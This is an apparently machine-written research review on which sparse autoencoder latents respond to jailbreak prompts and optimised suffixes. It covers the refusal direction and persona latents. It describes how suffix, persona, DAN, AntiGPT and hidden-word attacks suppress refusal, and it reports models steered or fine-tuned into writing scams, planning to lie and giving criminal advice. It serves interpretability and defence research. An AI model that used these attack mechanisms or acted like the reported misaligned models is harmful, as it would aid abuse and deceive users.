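# Which sparse autoencoder latents fire on jailbreak prompts and optimised suffixes

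## Jailbreaks, sparse autoencoders and what "few latents" can mean

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak prompt gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. An SAE rewrites a model's internal activations, long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short list of active units called latents. Researchers can often attach a meaning to a latent, such as French text or an apology. Several groups have applied SAEs to models under attack to see which latents become more or less active, and which of these affect whether the model refuses.

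The number of latents involved in a jailbreak affects how easily a developer can defend against it. If the jailbreak works by switching off three or four latents, the developer could monitor those or switch them back on. If it works through hundreds of small changes in latents that have little to do with refusal, there is no small set to monitor, and blocking one route probably leaves many others open. However, "few" and "many" have no fixed meaning across studies, which count different things under the same name.

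### Jailbreak prompts and optimised suffixes

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into wrapper attacks and rewriter attacks. A wrapper keeps the harmful request word for word and puts other text around it, such as a fictional persona or a demand for a fixed output format. A rewriter rephrases the request, for example as an appeal to expert authority, often with the help of another language model. With a wrapper, a researcher using an SAE can compare the model's activations on the same words in the plain and jailbroken prompts. Rewriters prevent this comparison because they change the words.

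An optimised suffix is a string, often unreadable, that a search algorithm finds and appends to a request to make the model comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, a gradient-guided search over tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes). Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and found that they also worked on some commercial assistants. Since the request stays intact, a suffix attack is a kind of wrapper. A persona wrapper means something to a human reader, so one can guess in advance that it will activate latents for fiction or role-play. The search, however, selects a suffix only for its effect on the model's output, and that effect may not involve anything a human would recognise. Suffixes are therefore the natural place to look for incidental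 latents.

Studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked prompts that draw a harmful answer according to a stated judge. The choice of judge affects the rate. Some studies search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which catches memorised refusals but counts a rambling, useless answer as a success. Others use a classifier trained to recognise harmful content.

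### Superposition and interference

For every token, a transformer language model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. We write h for this vector at one layer and one token. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, h has 4,096 entries. Researchers often work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the extent of h along that direction gives the strength of the concept.

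Language models plainly keep track of more than 4,096 concepts. The standard explanation of how they manage it is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. The price is feature interference, meaning that activating one feature disturbs the readings of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this down exactly. Let feature i have direction v_i (of length 1) and activation a_i, so that h is the sum of all the a_i v_i. A later part of the network that looks for feature j by projecting h onto v_j then gets

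v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i other than j.

The term a_j is the feature itself, and the sum is contamination from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with v_j. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the sum stays small. But an attacker can look for inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produce, which may make the sum large enough to obscure a_j.

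This does happen in small networks that researchers built for the purpose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used the same kind of model, with 100 features represented in 20 hidden units, because experimenters can measure its superposition exactly and raise or lower it by making the features rarer or more common.

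Stevinson and colleagues derived the most damaging perturbation from the geometry of the features, then compared it with the one found by a standard attack algorithm. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), while random perturbations scored about 0. As the feature geometry of different networks converged, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They found the predicted structure again in image classifiers, mostly ones into which they had inserted a narrow layer to force superposition. They claim that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, not that every attack depends on it. None of these experiments tested refusal in a language model, so interference remains a hypothesis for jailbreaks, though it has decent support in other settings.

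### The refusal direction

If interference is to explain a lost refusal, there has to be some direction whose reading gets disturbed. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed one. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one. That gives one candidate vector per layer and position, and they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation instructions while changing little else. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. (Gemma 7B, asked for the benefits of yoga, declined on the ground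 that yoga can be dangerous.)

If r is this direction scaled to length 1, the projection r·h measures how strongly the model expresses refusal at a given layer and token.

Arditi and colleagues also tested one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions by itself, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction in the plain and random-suffix runs, but the optimised suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless requests. They also examined the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that normally write most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads usually draw on the harmful instruction, but with the optimised suffix their attention shifted to the suffix and their output along the refusal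 direction collapsed. The random-suffix control makes the result convincing for this case, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one suffix and one model.

One reason to be careful with r is that researchers define it differently. Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless prompts, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. A successful jailbreak is harmful but not refused, so it falls on opposite sides of the two contrasts. Arditi and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting r for its effect on refusal, but they concede that their direction might also represent something like "harm" or "danger".

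Refusal also probably involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals, covering safety refusals as well as cases where the model lacks a capability or the request is underspecified. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. An SAE analysis found a shared core of refusal latents, plus others specific to a category. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two related findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, extracted at the instruction, from a refusal direction extracted just after it, and concluded that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while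 no longer refusing it. So r is a useful summary of refusal, and a change along it is worth explaining, but a jailbreak could also act in ways that r does not capture.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations collected from a finished model. In the notation of Assogba and colleagues, with the error written out, it amounts to two equations:

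z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h = W_dec z + b_dec + e

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output z is much longer than h, with tens of thousands of entries or more, and each entry is one latent. The decoder multiplies z by W_dec and adds another bias. Column i of W_dec is d_i, the decoder vector of latent i, which is the direction in which that latent pushes the reconstruction when it is active. The reconstruction error e is the part of h that the decoder fails to reproduce. All the latents of one trained SAE make up its dictionary.

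Papers often call a latent a "feature". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the concept the language model is supposed to represent. This distinction is sensible because it is an open question how well the learned units match the concepts.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A dictionary allowed to use more latents per token reconstructs h with less error, so training trades one off against the other. The Gemma Scope dictionaries that many studies treat as standard have an L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which is about 0.6% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384. Lieberum and colleagues measure the error by the fraction of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained, and also by how much worse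 the model's next-token predictions become when the reconstruction replaces h.

The choice of σ determines whether the number of active latents can vary with the input. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so an attack can change which latents are active but not how many. A JumpReLU SAE sets a separate threshold for each latent and keeps every latent that exceeds its threshold, so the number can rise or fall.

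There are too many latents to label by hand. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the usual automatic method, which is to collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a stronger language model for a short description of what they share. Such a label describes the inputs that activate the latent. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the encoder view, as opposed to the decoder view, which looks at the directions d_i themselves. A latent labelled "legal disclaimers" might or might not push the model towards refusing. A description drawn from ordinary passages may also mean little when the latent is active on a string of gibberish.

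To find out what a latent does, researchers intervene on it. Steering adds a multiple of its decoder vector, h' = h + α d_i, and leaves the model to carry on from there. Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value c. If the experimenter leaves the other latents alone and adds the error e back, clamping works out as

h' = h + (c − z_i) d_i,

which is steering with a strength that depends on how active the latent already was. Activation patching borrows the value from another run. One can take the jailbroken run, replace z_i with its value from the plain run, and see whether the model goes back to refusing.

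### The open dictionaries

Training good SAEs on a sizeable model takes a lot of compute, so much of the published work uses SAEs that others have released. Assogba and colleagues, for example, used public SAEs for all four of their models.

Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, though Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of these latents probably overlap. There are over 2,000 SAEs if each sparsity level is counted separately. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and about a million latents. Llama Scope, from a group led at Fudan University, covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It has two SAEs, one with 32,000 latents and one with 128,000, at each of four sites in all 32 layers, for a total of 256.

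The Qwen team's Qwen-Scope (2026) contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs cover every layer, but only the residual stream, and use top-k with k set to 50 or 100.

These suites mostly cover base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. This is a drawback for studying jailbreaks, because developers instil refusal largely through that training. Qwen-Scope has one chat model among its seven, and Gemma Scope adds a few SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Newer suites have moved towards chat models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that people deploy those versions. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family, has the fullest coverage. According to *Announcing Gemma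 Scope 2*, it has SAEs for every layer of all ten models, the base and chat versions at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every SAE for a base model has a counterpart tuned for the chat version. Users can choose SAEs with small (10–20), medium (30–60) or big (90–150) L0. The suite also includes transcoders, which approximate the computation a layer performs, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation.

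Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemma Scope* lists diagnosing jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms among its intended uses. In the same announcement, the interpretability team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, so it evidently regards them as useful tools but not as a solved method.

### Four counts under one name

Suppose a paper reports that a jailbreak "involves" forty latents. There are at least four things this could mean.

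"Few latents" could refer to the latents active on the prompt, but counting these tells us little about jailbreaks. Qwen-Scope defines them as the latents with z_j > 0 at the last token of the input. The size of that set is roughly L0, so it largely reflects a setting that the dictionary's makers picked. If a study instead pools over all tokens, longer prompts will tend to have higher counts because they contain more text, and a jailbreak wrapper can be many times longer than the request inside it.

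"Few latents" could mean that the jailbreak changed few latents. Counting them requires a plain version of the request for comparison and a decision about which tokens to compare. Assogba and colleagues average over the request's own tokens with and without the wrapper, while Arditi and colleagues, who worked without an SAE, looked at the last token. The count also needs a threshold, because almost any added text will alter some latents a little. Even asking for the answer in French will change many latents, so a count is hard to interpret without a control prompt that has the same length and format but does not jailbreak the model.

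"Few latents" could mean the latents shared across jailbreaks, which are active or change in the same way under many different attacks. Shared latents are often better evidence of a common mechanism, but some overlap is expected without one. If two prompts each activated 100 latents at random out of 16,384, they would share 0.6 of a latent on average. Actual latents differ enormously in how often they are active, and Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of ultra-frequent ones, which will turn up in any two prompts whatever their content. A wider dictionary can reduce the overlap. One general latent tends to split into several specialised ones, so two attacks that activate the same latent in a small dictionary may activate different ones in a large dictionary, even though the model is the same.

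Finally, "few latents" can mean the few latents whose change causes the behaviour. Only intervention can establish this, and the kind of intervention matters. Patching latents from the plain run into the jailbroken run can only identify latents that the jailbreak changed, since patching an unchanged latent does nothing. Steering can also act on latents that the jailbreak never changed, so a researcher may restore refusal by turning up a refusal latent and still learn little about how the jailbreak worked. Showing that ten latents restore refusal therefore doesn't show that the jailbreak works through them. There may also be several small sets that each suffice, in which case size alone is no reason to call the smallest one the mechanism.

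A latent can be causal without being active on the jailbroken prompt. If the attack works by switching off a refusal latent, that latent fires on the plain request but not on the jailbroken one.

### Splitting the shift along the refusal direction

There is a simple way to connect the latents that a jailbreak changed with the refusal it removed. Take one layer and one position, such as the last token before the model starts its answer. Let h be the activation for the plain request and h* the activation for the jailbroken one. The SAE equation holds for both:

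h = W_dec z + b_dec + e

h* = W_dec z* + b_dec + e*

Subtract the upper line from the lower. The bias b_dec cancels, and with Δ for "jailbroken minus plain",

Δh = Σ Δz_i d_i + Δe.

Now project both sides onto the refusal direction:

r·Δh = Σ Δz_i (r·d_i) + r·Δe.

The left side is the total change in the expression of refusal, which is negative when a jailbreak suppresses it. On the right, each latent contributes c_i = Δz_i (r·d_i), the change in its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with r. The last term is the error, the part of the change that the dictionary fails to capture. The formula holds exactly for any SAE, but a worse SAE leaves more of the change in the error term. Jailbreak text differs from the text most dictionaries were trained on, so the error term is worth checking before counting latents. Arditi and colleagues similarly projected the output of each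 attention head onto the refusal direction.

It also resembles the interference formula. If r is the direction of feature j, the latents that point along r correspond to a_j, and all the others, each overlapping slightly with r, make up the interference sum. A jailbreak can lower r·h by reducing the activations of the latents along r or by changing the activations of the others.

How many latents does it take? Counting all the nonzero c_i would give a large and useless number, since most are negligible. A better summary is the effective number of contributors:

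N = (Σ|c_i|)² / Σ c_i².

N equals n when n latents contribute equally, and 1 when a single latent accounts for the whole effect. For example, a jailbreak might lower refusal by 10 units through four latents, with contributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The squared sum is 100 and the squares add up to 42, so N is 100/42, or about 2.4. Another jailbreak might produce the same 10-unit drop through two hundred latents contributing 0.05 each. It would look identical to the first along r, but its squares add up to 0.5, so N is 200.

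This illustrates the question and is not a published result. Lieberum and colleagues have published a similar measure, an effective number of active latents computed from the entropy of their contributions, weighted by effect on the model's next-token prediction. An entropy-based count gives about 3.0 for the contributions 6, 2, 1 and 1, so the two measures roughly agree. However, theirs applies to single passages of text, not to the difference between two prompts.

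The two hundred small contributions are more plausible than they may seem. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016, so a latent with no connection to refusal whose activation changes by 3 would shift r·h by about 0.05 either way. Two hundred such shifts would add up to 10 only if nearly all had the same sign, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. With random signs they mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.7. But an algorithm that tries token after token and keeps whatever weakens refusal could align them, because it selects for combinations whose small overlaps add up, even though it makes no use of the latents. The random suffixes in the Qwen experiment left refusal in place, which fits this explanation and the rival one equally well.

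Because N uses absolute values, it has to be read alongside the signed total. A hundred contributions of +0.05 and a hundred of −0.05 also give N = 200, but they cancel, so refusal does not change.

A low N does not establish a cause either, because the contributions describe only one layer and a later layer might ignore part of the change. Conversely, a latent with no overlap with r at this layer has a c_i of zero, but it could still matter a great deal if it led later layers to write less along r. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues separated from refusal is an obvious candidate. N can suggest which latents to patch, but patching is still needed to establish a cause.

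### What each hypothesis predicts

We call a jailbreak's mechanism targeted if it acts through a small set of latents related to refusal, harm, or something like role-play that plausibly bears on both. It may instead act through interference, where many latents with unrelated meanings have overlaps that happen to add up.

| Quantity | Targeted mechanism | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on the prompt | No particular number | No particular number, but latents that seldom occur together |
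| Latents changed by the jailbreak | Possibly many, with a few large changes in latents related to refusal or harm | Many, most with unrelated labels |
| Latents shared across jailbreaks | The same few recur, even between readable wrappers and suffixes | Little overlap beyond what common wording and frequent latents explain |
| Latents whose change causes compliance | Patching back a handful restores refusal | Refusal returns gradually as more latents go back |
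| Effective number N | A few | Dozens or hundreds |

The last two rows provide most of the evidence for telling the two hypotheses apart. The number of active latents hardly helps, and a long wrapper will change many latents under either hypothesis.

The row on sharing is less clean than it looks. In the linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the most damaging perturbation depends on which two classes the attacker wants to confuse, and not on the particular input. Attacks with the same goal would then resemble each other, interference or no interference. An attacker who must choose among discrete tokens has less freedom to reach that optimum, and probably ends up at one of many different near misses. So I̶nterference

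 predicts less sharing than a targeted mechanism does, without ruling it out.

The number of latents a jailbreak acts through doesn't determine whether they are specific to refusal. A suffix might work through three latents with labels about, say, file formats and Portuguese verbs, because their decoder vectors happen to point away from r. A persona wrapper might instead reduce the activation of dozens of latents that each concern a particular category of refusal, like the category-specific latents in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Distinguishing these cases requires both the number of latents and their labels.

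The number of latents involved may also depend on which layer and tokens the SAE examines. In the Qwen experiment, the suffix drew the attention of a few heads away from the harmful instruction, and refusal then failed to appear at the last token. An SAE at the last token of a later layer could well show just one or two refusal latents switched off, while an SAE at the suffix tokens of an earlier layer might show a hundred unrelated latents that together captured those heads' attention. Both results would be accurate, so a small count at the last token is compatible with a large, incidental one at the suffix.

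## Jailbreak-related latents in large dictionaries of Claude and GPT models

Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 published the results of searching dictionaries of more than a million latents, trained on their own commercial models. Neither company set out to explain jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers found latents for harmful subjects and showed that some of them can change what the model does. OpenAI's researchers came across a latent that certain jailbreak prompts strongly activate.

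### Harmful topics in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working ones. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% of it may be in the error term, which a search for latents can't examine.

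The team could not read through millions of latents, so they searched with prompts. They wrote a sentence about a topic, checked which latents were most active on it, and often discarded any that were also active on a contrasting sentence. They found latents for security holes in code, racist slurs, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, and people who bide their time before a betrayal. Two concerned crime or weapons directly, one active on discussions of biological weapons and the other on scam emails.

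The closest thing to a refusal latent came from a different method, attribution, which estimates how much each latent pushed the model towards a given word. The team gave the model a plain request for instructions to make methamphetamine and calculated each latent's attribution for the word "cannot" in its refusal. The top latent was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. So on this request, recognising harm apparently contributed to the refusal. This result comes from a single prompt, and attribution only estimates what an intervention would show.

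The paper does not test whether any of these latents fire on jailbreaks. Its discussion lists "What features activate during jailbreaks?" among the questions the team wanted to study next, and Anthropic researchers later traced one jailbreak through a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents in the paper respond to harmful topics, which is a much weaker property than responding to jailbreaks specifically. A jailbreak that asks about pathogens would presumably activate the biological weapons latent, but so would a newspaper article about anthrax or a blunt request that the model refuses.

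### What clamping did to Claude

Templeton and colleagues tested many of these latents by clamping them one at a time, at every token. In their best-known example, which is unrelated to safety, they clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The scam email latent gave the result closest to a jailbreak. The model normally refuses to write an email requesting money, but with this latent clamped high it wrote a scam. With the secrecy latent raised, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With a latent for hatred and slurs raised, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, so its training against such abuse evidently still had some effect.

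Another experiment gives better evidence, because the latent was already active when the behaviour occurred. The team asked the model to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, but the model answered that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when the team raised it further, the model's answer included the word and stated that it could not forget it. Clamping a separate latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Because changing either latent was enough to correct the falsehood, it is hard to call either one the mechanism.

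Another latent was active on dialogue and on the notion of an assistant, and it responded to a wide range of prompts in the chat format. Clamping it to a negative value made the model answer that it was a person. The team speculated that the latent helps represent the model's assistant persona. Persona jailbreaks try to replace that persona, but the team did not check whether they lower the latent's activation.

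These tests show which way a latent pushes the model, but not that any prompt activates the latent as strongly. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results usually required setting latents to values outside the range observed on ordinary text. They suspect this is because related latents normally rise together, while the experimenter moves only one. A jailbreak can act only through text, and text that raised the scam latent would raise many others too.

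The team thought it unsurprising that these latents exist, since the human writing used to train the model includes many stories of betrayal and crime. They were more interested in when the latents activate. They distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying, and both from actually lying. They wrote that many of the latents could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any are. They also noted that they might be misled if the dictionary divided concepts up in an unhelpful way, or if a latent had effects that didn't match the text that activates it, though they had seen no sign of either.

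### How OpenAI found persona latents

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure discovered by Betley and colleagues. They found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, to write insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model, fine-tuned only on incorrect car advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

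To find out what had changed inside, they trained a top-k SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then ran the model before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 questions, chosen because they might draw out misaligned answers, and computed for each latent i

Δ_i = (average z_i after fine-tuning) − (average z_i before fine-tuning).

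The averages run over all tokens except those in the system message (the developer's standing instructions). This comparison resembles the change Δz_i between a plain and a jailbroken request, except that the model changes and the prompts stay the same. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models can therefore reveal a latent that matters for bad behaviour without anyone writing a jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues then averaged each latent's increase in activation over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest averages. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of the 40, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and they used these results to choose the final ten. Steering towards any of the ten made the original model misbehave, and steering away from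 them reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, ranked only tenth by increase. Most of the others concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, including one active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice and another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors.

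Their explanation is that the base model learned many kinds of character from its training text, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. One experiment supports this fairly directly. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent made it better at predicting the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones, which helps explain why fine-tuning on bad advice raises that latent. The latent also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

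The ten latents are those the filter kept, not all the latents behind emergent misalignment, and the filter considered only latents that rose. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents at the bottom of the ranking. Turning some of these back up made misaligned models behave properly again. Emergent misalignment therefore involves latents that fall as well as latents that rise, and a study of jailbreaks that lists only rising latents could miss important ones that fall.

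### What activates the toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues interpreted the latent by looking at the texts that activated it most, which in web documents were mostly quotations from morally dubious people. One was a conversation between wartime airmen joking about the buildings they had shot at, and another was an article about an annual award for sexist remarks. The latent often fired most strongly on a word with no obvious connection to toxicity. They think it tracks the kind of speaker over a long stretch of text more than particular words.

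They also searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. The texts that activated the latent most were jailbreak prompts, the answers to them, and passages that users themselves had described as offensive. The paper reproduces three of these chats. One is a persona jailbreak in which the user instructs a career counsellor to ignore law and ethics, and in the other two, users request offensive text.

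Wang and colleagues then ran a more systematic test on 15,000 prompts from a dataset of jailbreaks collected in the wild and 15,000 harmless instructions from another dataset. A second model judged which jailbreaks asked the assistant to adopt a detailed, rule-breaking persona, rather than, for instance, presenting the request as historical research. For each prompt, the team recorded the latent's highest activation and measured how well this number picked out the persona jailbreaks.

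The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the latent more than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group. A latent that could not distinguish the two groups would score 0.5. The toxic persona latent scored 0.96 against the harmless instructions and 0.93 against the other jailbreaks. The second score is more informative because it indicates that the latent responds to something about personas, not just to harmful requests or jailbreaks in general.

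This is the best evidence in either company's study that a specific latent goes with a specific kind of jailbreak, and it is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a detector from latents. There is still some doubt about what the latent is responding to. Detailed personas make prompts longer, and a latent's highest activation tends to be greater over a long prompt than over a short one. The harmless instructions were ordinary tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how the latent would react to a novelist asking for a convincing villain. The test also doesn't separate jailbreaks that worked from those the model refused.

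Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning and persona jailbreaks may affect the same part of the model. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding incorrect advice or insecure code. Some of these models began to mention alternative characters in their reasoning, including "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") and "AntiGPT", although the task hadn't included them. Both names come from well-known persona jailbreaks, but a model trained on text about jailbreaks could produce them without using the same latents.

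### Similar latents in open models

OpenAI's dictionary covers a model whose weights are private. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen looked for similar latents in two small public chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents, again with about 64 active per token, on roughly 70% ordinary text and 30% chat. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice to produce a misaligned version.

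Their comparison differs from OpenAI's in what counts as a "changed latent". They averaged the activations at the last token before the answer in the original and fine-tuned models, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector δ. They then ranked the latents by the cosine similarity between δ and each decoder vector d_i, and kept the top 200. A latent can rank highly because its direction resembles δ, even if its own activation z_i hardly changed.

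From those 200 they chose ten in each model by hand, guided by automatic labels and steering experiments. Two of the Llama latents concern jailbreaks. They call the first an "evil persona" latent. Its top examples include the DAN prompts that ask the character to be evil, and steering with it produced a character eager for destruction. The second latent's top examples include AntiGPT prompts, which tell the assistant to do the reverse of what it normally does, but it was also active on opposites and antonyms generally. It seems to represent the ordinary idea of opposites, which AntiGPT prompts happen to use, though someone who saw only the jailbreaks among its top examples might have labelled it a jailbreak latent.

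Removing the ten latents from a single layer considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers and left the models coherent, though some misalignment remained. However, many of the same latents also became more active in a control model fine-tuned on good medical advice. The increase was smaller there but still larger than Arditi and Chen expected, so fine-tuning itself may cause some of it. They also found far fewer misalignment-related latents with dictionaries trained on ordinary text than with dictionaries trained on chat. This is a reason not to conclude much from the absence of a jailbreak latent in a dictionary like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose training data contained no chats in the assistant format.

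Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, later tested the causal claim about personas on Qwen2.5 with a stronger control. They extracted a persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, a small but real increase over the roughly 1.1% for a random direction. In one case, removing a model's own persona direction roughly halved its misalignment. This work also concerns fine-tuned models, so it is not direct evidence about prompts that adopt a persona.

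### What top-activating examples can and can't establish

Most of the labels in these studies start from the texts that activated a latent most strongly. These texts can show that some jailbreaks activate the latent, but not that most do.

Suppose a researcher runs 500,000 chats through a model, as Arditi and Chen did, and keeps the 20 that activate a latent most. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the chats are jailbreaks and the latent is strongly active on 250 chats, 200 of them jailbreaks. All 20 top examples could easily be jailbreaks, even though the latent is strongly active on only 4% of jailbreaks (200 of 5,000). The top examples help show whether a chat is likely to be a jailbreak when the latent is very active, but a claim about jailbreaks in general depends on how often jailbreaks activate the latent.

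Templeton and colleagues also distinguished specificity from sensitivity. To measure specificity, they had another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched the label for each of four latents with straightforward meanings. Strong activations nearly always matched, while weaker ones matched less well. Sensitivity, meaning how reliably a latent activates on text that fits its label, was harder to measure because an unbiased sample of such text is difficult to generate. This is a little easier for jailbreaks, since collections of real ones exist. The 15,000-prompt test was valuable because it started from jailbreaks and measured the latent's response. But an AUROC compares rankings, so it doesn't give the share of persona jailbreaks on which the latent was active at all.

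The choice of texts also affects whether a latent looks related to jailbreaks. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from public web text that lacked the assistant-format conversations used in Claude's fine-tuning, so a latent could respond strongly to jailbreaks in deployment without having any among its top examples. For instance, the web examples for OpenAI's toxic persona latent give little reason to connect it with jailbreaks, and only the chat data made the connection obvious.

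A highly active latent does not necessarily affect the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function. In one of their examples, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five most influential but ranked only 70th by activation. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example, but the same problem applies to jailbreak prompts. A prompt that describes a cruel character will activate latents for cruelty because the model represents the character's cruelty, whether or not it goes on to play the part.

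The steering experiments don't quite establish that jailbreaks work by raising the toxic persona latent. OpenAI's experiments show that raising the latent can make GPT-4o give malicious answers to innocent questions, and the prompt test shows that persona jailbreaks raise it. I think it's plausible that persona wrappers work this way, but the two experiments used different prompts and measured different behaviour, and a jailbreak may raise the latent much less than the experimenters did. One could test this by taking persona jailbreaks that succeed, holding the latent at its value for the plain request, and seeing whether the model starts refusing again.

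## A hidden-word jailbreak traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a jailbreak from prompt to answer in one conversation with Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. OpenAI's experiments showed which prompts raise a latent's activation and what raising it can do, but did not follow a single jailbreak in this way. The user hid the word "bomb" in an innocuous phrase and asked Claude to work it out and explain straight away how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions, then broke off and refused. When the user asked plainly, it refused from the first word.

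### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE identifies the latents active at one layer, but not how they produce the latents at later layers. Attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sit between these layers. The MLP is a block of neurons that processes each token separately, and because it is non-linear, it is hard to measure how much a latent before it contributed to a latent after it. A transcoder addresses this by replacing the MLP with a sparse set of latents that predict the MLP's output from its input.

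Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, describe a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

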